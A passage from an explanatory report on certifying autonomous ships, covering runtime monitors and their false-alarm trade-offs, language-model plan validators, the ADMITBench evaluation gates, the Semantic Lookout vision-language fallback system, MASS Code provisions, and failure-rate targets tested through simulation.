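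Wan and colleagues prove that no monitor can escape this trade-off. Suppose the sensors have to distinguish a small boat from waves. Let *α* be the probability of allowing an unsafe action when the boat is there, *β* the probability of intervening when it is not, and *δ* a measure of how different the two situations look to the sensors, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). Then:

*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

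If *δ* is 0.9 and the owner accepts needless intervention in only 0.1 percent of checks, *α* is at least 0.099. The monitor will therefore allow an unsafe action in at least about one case in ten, however well its software uses the data. Better sensors or longer observation can raise *δ*, but longer observation requires detecting the boat when it is further away.

ASTM recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate in the system's specification and preventing rapid switching back and forth, known as chattering. For instance, the ship's monitor could switch to the fallback at 1,600 metres but return control only once the range exceeded 2,000 metres.

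Even correct interventions can reduce performance. The advanced controller is allowed to act only where the fallback could still rescue the ship, so a weak fallback forces it to be cautious too. Bansal and colleagues limit this loss by giving the advanced controller a second attempt. When the monitor rejects an action, it sends back the limit that the action would break, and the planner tries again within that limit. The fallback acts only if the second attempt also fails. A ship's planner might use the second attempt to turn instead of stopping, although the ship would travel another 31 metres during five seconds of recalculation.

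Black-box Simplex can also be less intrusive than the controller it supervises. In a test with four aircraft, the collision-avoidance networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart by making large detours. With the decision module controlling when to intervene, the aircraft flew straighter paths and stayed at least 1,600 feet apart, still above the required minimum.

### Validators for language models

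The same pattern can protect a system from a language model's mistakes. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) illustrates this with a 2023 experiment by Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati. GPT-4 was asked to plan how to rearrange blocks, and 40 of its 100 first plans were valid. A conventional program then checked each plan against the puzzle's rules and sent the errors back to GPT-4 for revision. After the revisions, 88 plans were valid.

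In another version, GPT-4 checked its own plans and approved 38 of 45 invalid ones. Current models would do much better on both tasks, but the comparison still shows why the checker should be independent of the planner. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) warns that many validators in today's guardrail software are themselves learned and prone to error.

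Twelve of the 100 problems still had no valid plan at the end. Unlike the blocks in these problems, a ship keeps moving while the model revises its plan, so a validator at sea also needs a deadline and a fallback.

If the check is statistical, repeated attempts also raise the chance that an unsafe plan gets through. Suppose a validator wrongly accepts 5 percent of unsafe plans. Wan and colleagues calculate that if a model submits ten unsafe plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. They propose controlling the error for the whole set of permitted actions at once. A ship's monitor could compute the safe courses and speeds and let the language model choose only among those.

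#### ADMITBench

Most industrial decisions lack the exact rules of a block puzzle. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test language models that advise the operators of chemical plants. A model might correctly diagnose a loss of cooling in a reactor but recommend an action that relies on a faulty sensor or exceeds its authority. ADMITBench therefore evaluates the proposed action separately from the diagnosis, using five gates. The last column suggests how the gates might apply to a language model that recommends a turn at sea.

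| Gate | What the evaluator checks | Possible check on a ship |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and valid | The advice includes a course, a speed and its data sources |
| T1 | The evidence is available and current | The radar plot is recent |
| T2 | The advice addresses the relevant hazard | It takes account of the fishing boat ahead |
| T3 | Authority and procedure permit the action | The master has allowed the model to propose turns |
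| T4 | The predicted physical result is acceptable | A simulated turn leaves enough distance and depth |

Conventional rules and simulations decide whether an action passes each gate. An action that fails any gate gets no overall score. The score for eligible actions is a weighted average in which T3 counts for 20 percent, so without the gate, an action that exceeded the model's authority but was otherwise perfect could still score 0.80.

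The correct answer can also be to wait, verify or pass the decision to a person. In one distillation-column case, the model must escalate because it lacks the authority to act.

The August 2026 release of ADMITBench covers two types of plant but doesn't report how often current models pass. Misra and colleagues plan to publish model results later. Engineers run the test in advance, so it can't take over a running plant as a monitor might, and its verdicts are only as good as the rules people write for each plant.

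### Why stopping is not always safe at sea

Mehmood and colleagues suggest that an autonomous car could steer to the side of the road and stop. This makes their safety proof easy, because a vehicle that is safe when stopped can stay where it is. A ship has no roadside, and stopping can be dangerous for several reasons.

A stopped ship drifts with the current. A one-knot current carries it 31 metres a minute, so it would reach a shoal 600 metres downstream in about 19 minutes. Stopping there only gives more time to act, and the monitor would have to include the drift in its calculation. The MASS Code's contingency plans cover this case.

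The monitor must also allow for the movement of other ships. Suppose another ship is approaching head-on at 12 knots and does not react. If own ship slows to a stop at a constant rate over 1,200 metres, the other ship covers 2,400 metres in the same time. Adding the delays and a 150-metre gap, the monitor would have to switch at about 4,240 metres (2.3 nautical miles). Own ship would then be stopped with the other ship 150 metres away and still approaching. Turning to starboard early would be a much better fallback.

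Stopping also does not end the ship's duties under COLREG. Under Rule 3, a vessel is under way unless it is at anchor, aground or made fast to the shore. A drifting ship therefore still has to keep a look-out and may have to give way, as Alexandra 1 should have done while it waited for its pilot off Jebel Ali. A ship that cannot manoeuvre because of an exceptional circumstance may signal that it is "not under command", which requires most other vessels to keep clear. But a ship whose camera software has failed may not qualify if its engine and rudder still work.

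A ship that stops in a narrow channel may also block it, leaving a large vessel behind with no room to pass and too little distance to stop. Other fallbacks have limits of their own:

| Fallback | Where it can work | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and drift | Open water with little traffic | Near shoals or in a channel |
| Hold position with thrusters | Light wind and current | Strong wind or current, or a loss of power |
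| Anchor | Shallow water with a suitable seabed | Deep water, or a channel that other ships need |
| Slow down and continue | When the crew need more time | When low speed weakens the steering |
| Turn away | When there is clear water to one side | When there are shoals or ships on both sides |

ASTM's formula requires at least one fallback to work wherever the ship operates, but it can be a different one in different places. The standard also requires a priority scheme for choosing among the available fallbacks, such as taking the one with the lowest risk. For an aircraft close to the ground, the choice may be as simple as pulling up. A ship's monitor would need data on the depth, the current, the traffic and the room on each side to choose a fallback, and some of that information may be visible only in a camera image.

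## A vision-language model that chooses the fallback manoeuvre

The blue-and-white flag for the letter A warns that divers are in the water nearby. A collision-avoidance program that relies on radar would treat a buoy carrying this flag as a small obstacle and might pass a few metres away, directly over the divers. A burning boat needs a much wider berth than other boats of the same size. In both cases the right manoeuvre depends on the danger the object indicates as well as its position, and a detector trained on a fixed list of vessel types may have no category for either object.

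*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes Semantic Lookout, an experimental system that uses a vision-language model to choose a ship's fallback manoeuvre. Between an alert and the moment a remote operator takes control, the model picks one short manoeuvre from a list that other software has checked.

### How long an operator needs to take over

The value of such a system depends on how long the interval lasts. Christensen and colleagues cite three studies. Shyshova and colleagues (2024) concluded from experiments with highly automated inland vessels that takeovers can take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. A survey about conventional merchant ships by Wróbel and colleagues (2025) suggested that officers need minutes to respond and understand the situation, partly because they may have to walk to the controls. In a controlled study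 by Veitch and colleagues (2024), operators performed worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one and when they lacked decision support. Having 20 seconds to respond instead of 60 also affected the outcome.

A ship travelling at 12 knots covers about 120 metres in 20 seconds and 1,100 metres in three minutes, so the difference between these estimates matters. The 20-second estimate comes from simplified trials and the three-minute estimate from a survey, and neither can replace measurements at the centre that will control the ship. Christensen and colleagues know of no published demonstration that one operator can supervise several vessels acceptably in realistic conditions.

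Certifiers have little other analysis to draw on. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) reports that few hazard analyses of automated ships explicitly consider the remote operations centre. One exception is the European Maritime Safety Agency's risk assessment tool. Analysts who use it to judge the centre as a safeguard consider the operators' response time and workload as well as the equipment.

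### From alert to joystick

#### Recognising an unfamiliar scene

The first part of the chain is a monitor that looks for scenes unlike those in its reference set. GPT-4o writes one sentence about whatever matters for navigation in the current camera image. A second model converts the sentence into a vector **e**, a list of numbers, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The program then compares **e** with the vectors **e**ᵢ of 1,000 ordinary scenes:

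score = 1 − the largest value of cos(**e**, **e**ᵢ)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so a score near 0 means the scene closely resembles an ordinary one. The monitor raises an alert when the score exceeds 0.2375. When the researchers compared each ordinary scene with the rest, 95 percent scored below this threshold.

In a small test, the monitor flagged all ten anomalies, including a dock on fire and floating containers, but it also flagged about 4 percent of 100 ordinary images. The researchers had made the anomalies by editing images from the same collection, which may have made them easier to spot. The monitor processes an image every one to two seconds. Even at the slower rate, flagging 4 percent of ordinary images would mean 72 false alerts an hour, far too many for an operator responsible for several vessels.

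A monitor like this could meet even a strict reading of the MASS Code's clause on detecting when a system has left its design domain. But it can react only to what is in GPT-4o's sentence about the scene. If that sentence leaves out the diver's flag, it describes an ordinary harbour and the monitor's score stays low. In a separate test described below, GPT-4o scored only 0.35 out of 1 for recognising the hazard in diver-flag scenes.

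#### Building the menu

After an alert, the system uses a single image from a forward camera to work out where the boat could go:

1. A neural network called eWaSR marks each pixel as water or not water.
2. For each water pixel **u**, the program calculates the clearance *D*(**u**), which is the distance in pixels to the nearest pixel that is not water.
3. It draws short, straight paths ahead of the bow and projects them onto the image.
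4. It keeps a path only if every visible point lies on water and has *D*(**u**) ≥ 40.
5. It selects up to 15 of the remaining paths, spread widely across the image, and numbers them. Number 0 means holding position, or station-keeping.

Forty pixels represent a much shorter distance close to the bow than far away, so the margin is smallest where the boat has the least room. Christensen and colleagues call the pixel margin a proxy and would add radar, lidar or stereo cameras in a production system. A certifier would also notice that the software checking the paths relies on a neural network, eWaSR. If eWaSR mistakes a dark hull for water, the menu of paths may include one that leads straight into the hull.

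#### Choosing a path

The vision-language model receives the image with the numbered paths drawn on it and an instruction to prefer 0 if uncertain. It returns three texts of up to 15 words each, on what the image shows, why that matters and what to do, followed by a path number and a confidence score. Because the reasons come before the choice, they could influence it, whereas CORALL's model explained its action only after choosing it.

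The boat holds position if the model's answer is late or unusable, or if no path passes the checks. It is unclear what happens when the model gives an out-of-range number. In the written description, the boat holds position after any non-conforming answer, but the printed formula clips the number to the permitted range, which would normally turn an answer of 20 into path 15. The program fixes the paths to the map when the alert comes in, so a slow answer doesn't shift them relative to the shore. The boat then follows the chosen path at one knot, and the model does not choose again.

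#### Taking control

The operator can intervene with a joystick at any time. The software blends the two commands:

force = (1 − *α*) × automation + (0.5 + 0.5*α*) × operator

When the operator moves the joystick, *α* starts to rise from 0 to 1 over a set transition time. At first, the operator's command has half weight and the automation's has full weight. Suppose the automation is pushing the boat forward and the operator pulls back equally hard. Half the forward force initially remains. The two commands cancel each other one third of the way through the transition, and the net force then reverses. The handover is smooth, but a certifier would need to know the transition time before accepting it as immediate.

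### Describing the hazard

The researchers collected 40 harbour scenes, ten for each of four hazards. The diver's flags and people overboard were real, but the researchers created the fires and warning signs by using an image generator to edit photographs taken from the boat. They tested 21 combinations of models and settings, running each three times on every scene.

In the first experiment, GPT-5 scored each model's three texts against a short reference answer written by people. Recognising the hazard counted for half the score, explaining its implications for a quarter, and proposing a sensible action for a quarter. The five best trade-offs between speed and understanding all came from OpenAI models. GPT-5 has a setting that controls how much it reasons before it answers.

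| Model and setting | Mean time | All scenes | Fire | Diver's flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.7 s | 0.830 | 0.964 | 0.534 |
| GPT-5, minimal | 7.1 s | 0.833 | 0.966 | 0.508 |
| GPT-5, low | 17.2 s | 0.845 | 0.972 | 0.512 |
| GPT-5, medium | 30.0 s | 0.866 | 0.966 | 0.593 |
| GPT-5, high | 59.2 s | 0.866 | 0.964 | 0.615 |

Waiting almost a minute for an answer instead of six seconds raised the overall score by less than 0.04, so the faster models look like the better choice for this job. But the average obscures a serious weakness in recognising the diver's flag, the hazard for which meaning matters most. No model scored above 0.615 on it, though all recognised the fires fairly well. Models often mistook the flag for an ordinary buoy or missed it. Some still recommended slowing down and keeping clear, which would sound sensible to an operator even though the model had not understood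 the scene.

The judge model's input did not show which company's model had written an answer, but the judge might still favour texts that resemble its own. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably recognise the flag more often.

### Choosing among the paths

The second experiment tested whether the model picked a sensible path. For each scene, at least 11 people marked every option they found acceptable and chose the best one. An option counted as acceptable if at least 60 percent of them accepted it, and up to three options could count as best. The system used the majority answer from three calls to the model and held position if all three answers differed.

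GPT-5 on its low setting did best, making an acceptable choice in 27 of the 40 scenes and one of the best choices in 19. Christensen and colleagues compared it with fixed rules that ignore what the scene means. The two strongest rules were always to hold position and always to take the path furthest to starboard. The table shows the number of acceptable choices.

| Hazard (10 scenes each) | GPT-5, low | Always hold position | Always go to starboard |
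|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Warning sign | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Diver's flag | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Person overboard | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 27 | 18 | 20 |

The model did better overall because it handled all four hazards reasonably well, whereas each fixed rule failed badly on at least one. Always going to starboard did slightly better than the model on flags and people overboard, the two hazards shown in real photographs, but with ten scenes per hazard, a difference of one or two scenes is weak evidence. The starboard path was the best one in only 5 of the 40 scenes.

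The overall lead is uncertain too. The 95 percent interval for the share of acceptable choices is 52 to 80 percent for GPT-5 and 35 to 65 percent for always going to starboard. GPT-5 low was also the best of 21 candidates on these same scenes, so part of its lead may be luck. Fifteen of the 21 did no better than the starboard rule. GPT-5 low's share of acceptable choices also fell from 68 to 59 percent when the researchers told it to choose a path whenever one was clearly safe, instead of preferring 0 when uncertain.

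A model that gave good descriptions did not necessarily choose good manoeuvres. GPT-4.1 scored 0.830 for understanding, but for every hazard its results matched those of always holding position, which suggests that it almost always stopped or that its votes split. An auditor who read only its descriptions would greatly overestimate its ability to choose a path.

Christensen and colleagues treat the raters' agreement as a proxy for reasonable behaviour, because these scenes have no single correct answer. The Japanese scheme had stricter requirements for its assessors, who needed ship-handling experience in the relevant waters. Christensen's raters also saw the same single image as the model, so they could miss the same things outside the frame.

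### Moving away from a fire

The third experiment measured distance instead of opinion. The researchers marked the position *h* of the fire in each of the ten fire scenes and simulated the boat moving along the chosen path at one knot. If the boat starts at *x*₀ and reaches *x* after a given time, the change in its distance from the fire is:

Δ*d* = |*x* − *h*| − |*x*₀ − *h*|

A positive value means that the boat has moved away. These are the averages:

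| Choice | After 10 s | After 30 s | After 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low | −0.3 m | +1.1 m | +3.5 m |
| Keep course | −4.0 m | −4.3 m | −4.3 m |
| Go to starboard | −2.6 m | −2.9 m | −2.9 m |
| Hold position | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |

The model clearly did better than keeping course or going to starboard, both of which took the boat towards the fire on average. Its advantage over staying put was small. In one scene the boat gained 19.5 metres after a minute, and without that scene the average gain would be about 1.7 metres. Every path led forward, so the boat couldn't back away from a fire ahead.

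The simulation also starts when the boat begins to move and leaves out the roughly 17 seconds the model took to answer. If an operator took control 20 seconds after the alert, the boat would have moved for about three seconds and covered 1.5 metres, so the choice of path would hardly matter. It would matter much more if the operator needed minutes to take control. The boat could also drift towards the fire during those 17 seconds, which would cancel some of the distance it later gained. The simulation had no current or wind, and the fire stayed in one place.

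### Five runs on the water

The last experiment combined the parts of the chain on milliAmpere1, a five-metre research vessel, in a sheltered harbour. The researchers set out a diver's flag on a blue buoy and did five runs, each with a different operator in a remote operations centre. They raised the alert by hand, so the runs did not test the anomaly monitor. GPT-5 on its medium setting took about 30 seconds to choose. In the run that Christensen and colleagues illustrate, the model identified the flag to starboard and picked a path to the left of it. The operator then took over and steered to a dock.

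All five operators took over and reached the dock without a collision, although three had never driven a boat and none had controlled one remotely. This is reasonable evidence that the parts work together. The trials are a poor measure of takeover time, because the researchers brought each operator to the control station only after the model had decided and the boat had started its manoeuvre, and the operators knew they would have to take control.

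In interviews afterwards, operators described problems that a larger trial should examine. Several had been unsure whether the automation was steering or only making a suggestion. They found the texts too long to read when they had to act, despite the 15-word limits. Those who watched the camera tended to miss information on the map, and they asked for the hazard and the boat's path to be shown on the camera image.

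### A learned component inside the fallback

Semantic Lookout reverses the Simplex arrangement, in which the fallback is the simple, proven component. Conventional software can steer the boat in normal conditions, and the neural networks take over in unusual situations, where they are hardest to test.

The menu is supposed to make this acceptable, and it rules out some failures. The model cannot invent a command, increase the speed or send the boat along a path that the water check has rejected. A tester can confirm these limits without understanding how the model works, by testing the surrounding program with every number from 0 to 15 and with malformed, late and missing answers.

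But the menu restricts only geometry, so a path over the divers can pass every check because it lies on open water. Wan and colleagues' guarantee for runtime monitors requires a limit on the chance that the permitted actions include an unsafe one, and Semantic Lookout has no such limit for hazards that depend on meaning. If every option were safe, a certifier could ignore the model's mistakes, but there would also be little need for the model. When some options are dangerous, safety depends on the model's choice, and its best version failed to make an acceptable one in 13 of the 40 scenes.

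The default is not reliably safe either. Raters found holding position unacceptable in 22 of the 40 scenes, including nine of the ten with a diver's flag. If a call to the model failed, the boat would therefore often do something that most people would not have chosen.

The system might work as well if the model only named the type of hazard and a written rule then selected the manoeuvre. In these 40 scenes, a rule of holding position for fires and signs and going to starboard for flags and people overboard would have selected an acceptable manoeuvre 27 times, the same number as GPT-5. This comparison favours the rule, because it assumes that the model always names the hazard correctly and because the rule was picked with the results already known. The rule would also have selected one of the best options in only 13 scenes, compared with 19 for GPT-5. Still, an auditor could read the rule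 in advance and test separately how often the model recognises each hazard.

### Whether the adopted MASS Code changes the fit

Christensen and colleagues describe their design as aligned with the MASS Code, but they worked from a 2024 draft. The adopted text, IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), keeps the main features they relied on: a predefined fallback state, notice to the operators, immediate override, and the master's approval of any change to the voyage plan. Semantic Lookout does not change the voyage plan. The comparison is partly an analogy, since the Code covers cargo ships and milliAmpere1 is a small ferry prototype.

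Three provisions make the claim less secure:

- **When the fallback begins.** Under II/8.3.3, a system that leaves its design domain puts the ship only in a degraded state if the ship can stay within its envelope. An unfamiliar image would not by itself trigger the fallback, so the owner would have to define the envelope to exclude hazards that the ordinary software cannot interpret.
- **What counts as predefined.** Under II/8.4.2, the conditions, actions and procedure for entering and leaving a fallback state should be predefined and testable. Semantic Lookout has fixed rules for generating paths, but the paths themselves are new each time. The ship's MASS Record has a column for the "predefined fallback response", and an Administration would have to decide whether "one of up to 15 paths, chosen by a model" is specific enough to go there.
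- **How the operator overrides it.** The means of override should be independent of the system it controls (III/16.5). Semantic Lookout blends the joystick command with the automation's command in software, which may not be independent enough, and its gradual transition may not count as immediate.

IMO also expects remote operators to know where control is being exercised (III/18.2.4), but some operators in the trial did not know this. The general design still fits the adopted Code, but this version would probably need changes before an Administration could approve it as a ship's fallback.

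### What a certifier could accept

The evidence could support a supervised trial in a small area, with someone on board who can stop the boat. A certifier could also accept the limits on the model's commands after testing the program that enforces them. Approving the model to act alone for several minutes would require evidence that the study was too small to provide. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps and present their work as a proof of concept.

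| Gap | What the study covered | What a certifier could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 40 scenes, half of them AI-edited, and five runs, all in one harbour | Many more scenes from the intended waters, none of them used to choose the model or its instructions |
| Night and weather | No tests in darkness, glare, rain or spray | Results for each condition in the design domain |
| Other traffic | Single images, and one choice with no replanning | Encounters with moving ships, and repeated checks of the path |
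| Loss of the network link | A model reached over the internet and a remote joystick | A model on board, and trials that cut the link during a manoeuvre |
| Wrong choice from the menu | Rates of acceptable and best choices, overall and for each hazard | Separate rates for needless stops and for paths towards people or fire |

The lack of traffic tests is a serious gap, even though the model chooses from a small menu. A path that was clear when the camera took the image may cross a ferry's route 30 seconds later, and nothing in the selection process checks the path against COLREG. A conventional collision-avoidance system could reject such paths before they reached the model and keep checking the chosen one as the boat moved. That system would need the authority to stop or redirect the boat, so the design would again include a monitor of the usual kind.

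Losing the link would disable two safeguards, because the operator could no longer steer and the boat could no longer reach the model. The boat would then hold position if it had not yet received a choice. If the link failed while an operator was taking over, the blending software would return control to the automation, and the boat might resume the path the operator had been trying to leave. The Code calls for measures against disconnection, including a fallback state where necessary (III/17.2.9). Christensen and colleagues suggest testing smaller open models that could run on board, so that the boat could still choose a path without a connection. Someone would then have to repeat the experiments, since the published results are for much larger models.

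## How much testing a failure-rate target demands

Forty harbour scenes and five runs on the water were too few to approve a model that chooses a ship's fallback manoeuvre. The number needed depends on how rarely the function may fail. Other industries set that limit through functional safety, the branch of engineering that assigns a failure-rate target to each function that protects people from a hazard. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025), a paper for the Royal Institution of Naval Architects, applies the method to a ship's camera-based collision avoidance. The method produces a target and a long list of required evidence, but nobody could practically do enough testing at sea to show that a ship had met the stricter targets.

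### From a hazard to a target

Barker and colleagues begin with IEC 61508, one of the standards that the MASS Code lists for software. An analyst identifies a hazard, judges how likely and how harmful it is, and works out how much of the risk each safety function has to remove. The answer is a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For functions that work continuously, or that the ship needs more than once a year, the standard defines the levels by the rate of dangerous failures:

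| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the highest permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,142 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,416 years |

The paper does not give a number for its example, but one could be worked out as follows. Suppose the owner and the Administration will accept one serious collision from failed avoidance in 10,000 ship-years, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour. If an operator with a separate radar picture would prevent nine out of ten such collisions, the avoidance system itself can be allowed about 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which is on the border between levels 2 and 3. Without the operator, the target becomes ten times stricter. Barker and colleagues likewise expect stricter targets as a ship's system moves from giving advice that a person authorises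 to making decisions alone.

They then classify the technology with TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on using AI in safety functions. A system that can make decisions automatically is at usage level A1, and one that cannot is at A2. A separate class describes how well existing methods can handle the technology. Class 1 software fits the existing standards, class 2 needs additional methods, and class 3 has no known adequate methods. A camera network with fixed weights and a radar backup would be in class 2. If it kept learning at sea with nothing to check it, it would be in class 3. Barker and colleagues advise against using class 3 technology on its own in a safety function.

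For the camera network, they list what a developer should specify about the training data: its size, the objects, weather and regions it covers, how it should be labelled, and by how many independent annotators. They add evidence about the organisation, such as an AI management system, an impact assessment and incident reporting. Under their "crawl, walk, run" strategy, a ship starts with tight operating limits and close human control, and the owner relaxes both as evidence accumulates.

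All this helps a certifier judge how carefully the developer worked, but none of it gives a failure rate. The same is true of ordinary software under IEC 61508. Engineers calculate failure rates for random hardware faults, but for software the standard mostly prescribes development methods that become stricter with each level. Engineers have used those methods for decades. They have no comparable experience linking a given number of annotators to 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, so a certifier who wants that failure rate has to get it from testing.

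### The rule of three

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). If a ship has had no failures, a tester can ask which rate would have made such a clean record only 5 percent likely:

e^(−*λT*) = 0.05

*λ* = −ln(0.05) / *T* = 2.996 / *T* ≈ 3 / *T*

Any higher rate would have made the clean record even less likely. Statisticians therefore call 3/*T* the 95 percent upper bound on the rate, a shortcut known as the rule of three. To support a claim of 10⁻⁷ per hour, *T* must be 30 million hours, or about 3,400 ship-years without a dangerous failure. A hundred ships running day and night would take 34 years to accumulate that much time.

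A single failure raises the bound to 4.74/*T* and the required testing to 47 million hours. A system that only just meets the target, at 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, would very probably fail the test, because it would average three failures in 30 million hours and have only a 5 percent chance of none. Even a system with a tenth of that failure rate would have at least one failure in about a quarter of such tests.

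Butler and Finelli made this case for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They worked at NASA, where a typical requirement was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one failure would take 10¹⁰ hours of testing on average, which is over 1.1 million years with one unit on test or 114 years with 10,000 units. A good estimate would need far more than one failure.

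Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Part of their argument is Bayesian, meaning that it updates a prior opinion about the failure rate with evidence. If a tester starts out favouring no rate over any other and sees *T* hours without failure, the chance of another *t* hours without failure is *T*/(*T* + *t*). After one failure-free year, the chance of a second is one half. A certifier who wanted to be 99 percent sure of a failure-free year would first need 99 failure-free years. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can scientifically justify claiming "relatively modest".

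Redundancy could make a strict failure-rate target easier to demonstrate if the components fail independently. Two detectors that each miss one dangerous encounter in 10,000 would then together miss only one in 100 million. But Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can confirm independence at such low rates.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, defends measurement by showing that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. He worries that standards will therefore leave it out, and that developers who merely follow them will miss chances to reduce risk. His position is compatible with Butler and Finelli's, because their objection applies mainly to rates below 10⁻⁷. The upper limit of level 1 requires 300,000 hours without a failure, which ten ships could record in about three and a half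 years. This is a further reason to put a runtime monitor around a neural network, because the network may then only need to meet a target that testers can check.

### When the software changes

The rule of three assumes that *λ* stays the same throughout the test, so a test record applies only to one version of the software in one set of conditions. Suppose a developer releases ten versions of a detector and each runs for 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. The combined 30 million hours support a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour only if all ten versions had the same failure rate. The current version's own 3 million hours support only 10⁻⁶.

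Updates often fix faults, so hours logged on older versions often understate the present system's safety. But a repair can also introduce a new fault, and retraining can change every weight in a network. A developer might get some credit for old hours by showing that an update changed only the chart display, but a retrained detector has no such boundary between what changed and what didn't. If the component is a hosted language model, the owner may not even know when the current version's hours began.

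Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which predict the failure rate of repaired software from the history of its repairs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.0008 as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years at normal running speed, because a bug that rare hardly ever causes a failure.

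### Simulation as the reply

Simulators can run many encounters at once, faster than real time and without endangering anyone. DNV's *Proving the case for simulation-based testing* argues that real-world tests cannot provide all the assurance that highly automated ships need. Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2023), also at DNV, expect simulation to be important for documenting that such ships follow COLREG.

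A failure-rate target is easier to test for ships than for aircraft controls, because a tester can count encounters instead of hours. Suppose a ship has to act to avoid another vessel once every two hours. A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour is then 2 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter, and by the rule of three, a tester needs 15 million simulated encounters without a dangerous failure. If each takes one second to run, a hundred processors can finish in under two days.

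Butler and Finelli accept that testers can measure very low failure rates in a system that rarely receives a new input and runs quickly in a test. They doubt that many real-time systems qualify, partly because somebody also has to decide whether each answer was correct. Experts could not do this for 15 million encounters by watching animations, as the Japanese experts did for about a hundred.

#### Scoring encounters and choosing the next one

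Temporal logic can replace the expert for requirements that someone has written down. In *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, Torben and colleagues (2022) use it to give each simulated encounter a robustness score. The sign of the score shows whether the ship met the requirement, and the size shows by how much. For the requirement "always stay at least 200 metres from the other ship", the score could be the smallest distance minus 200. A closest approach of 260 metres would then score +60, and one of 150 metres would score −50.

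The scores also help the program decide what to test next. This matters because even four variables with 50 values each, such as the other ship's speed, bearing, course and distance, produce 6.25 million combinations. Torben and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the score of an untested encounter from similar ones and attaches an uncertainty to the estimate. The search goes roughly like this:

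1. Simulate a few encounters and record their scores.
2. Estimate the average score *μ* and the standard deviation *σ* for every other combination.
3. Simulate a combination where *μ* is low or *σ* is large, and update the estimates.
4. Stop on finding a negative score, or when the estimates are safely positive everywhere, for example when *μ* − 2*σ* is above zero.

If *μ* is 80 metres and *σ* is 30, the lower limit is +20, so the program can postpone simulating that encounter. If *σ* is 60, the limit is −40, so the program should simulate it.

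A search that finds no failures supports a claim about the whole range of encounters, including ones that were not simulated. But that claim depends on similar encounters having similar scores. Collision-avoidance software often contains sharp thresholds, such as the 10° limit in the rule set that treats another ship as ahead when it is within 10° of the bow. The ship might behave well at 9° and 12° but badly at 10.1°, and a smooth model could miss such a narrow band.

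#### Other ships that try to cause a collision

A newer method controls the surrounding traffic throughout the encounter. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, used reinforcement learning to train a program to steer two ships towards a third, which carried the collision-avoidance system under test. The program could set up to five new waypoints for each of the two ships, with turns of at most 30°. Training rewarded it for heading towards an interception and for avoiding abrupt changes. The method doesn't require access to the avoidance system's code, so a manufacturer could submit a compiled copy and keep its design secret.

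The best of three learning methods caused a collision in 68 of the 100 traffic situations it had trained on. Repeated training runs caused collisions in 64 to 69 situations and took 5.4 days each on average. These figures are not failure rates, because the other ships were trying to collide and nobody knows how often real ships would move that way. In some situations the attacking ships were too slow or too far away to reach their target, so the absence of a collision does not always show that the avoidance system worked well.

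Sitorus and colleagues then changed the avoidance system to turn to port instead of starboard. Without further training, the attacking program caused only 19 collisions. After another full round of training, on an equal mix of both versions, it caused 55 with either one. A certifier who reran the old test might have concluded that the update had made the ship much safer, when most of the apparent improvement came from the test being fitted to the old software.

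An update can therefore weaken evidence from simulation as well as from hours at sea. The tester has to repeat the search and should allow days of computing for it. An adversarial search is good at finding faults to repair, but estimating the failure rate requires encounters drawn in the proportions the ship will meet. Glomsrud and colleagues (2024), in *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design*, use simulation for the more limited purpose of checking whether each part of a ferry meets its contract with the other parts. They hold that assurance also needs formal evidence.

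### What the simulator has to get right

Millions of clean runs are worth little if the simulated sea leaves out what causes accidents. Let *p* be the chance of a dangerous failure in an encounter that the simulator represents correctly, and *q* the share of real encounters that it does not. Even if the ship failed in every one of the latter, its overall chance of failure per encounter would be at most:

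*p* + *q*

More simulation runs can lower the bound on *p* as far as the computing budget allows, but they don't change *q*. If one real encounter in 100,000 involves something missing from the simulator, such as an unlit wooden boat among breaking waves, then *q* is 10⁻⁵, fifty times the target of 2 × 10⁻⁷. The ship might still cope with the boat, but the simulation would provide no evidence that it does.

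Validating the simulator means comparing each part of it with the world:

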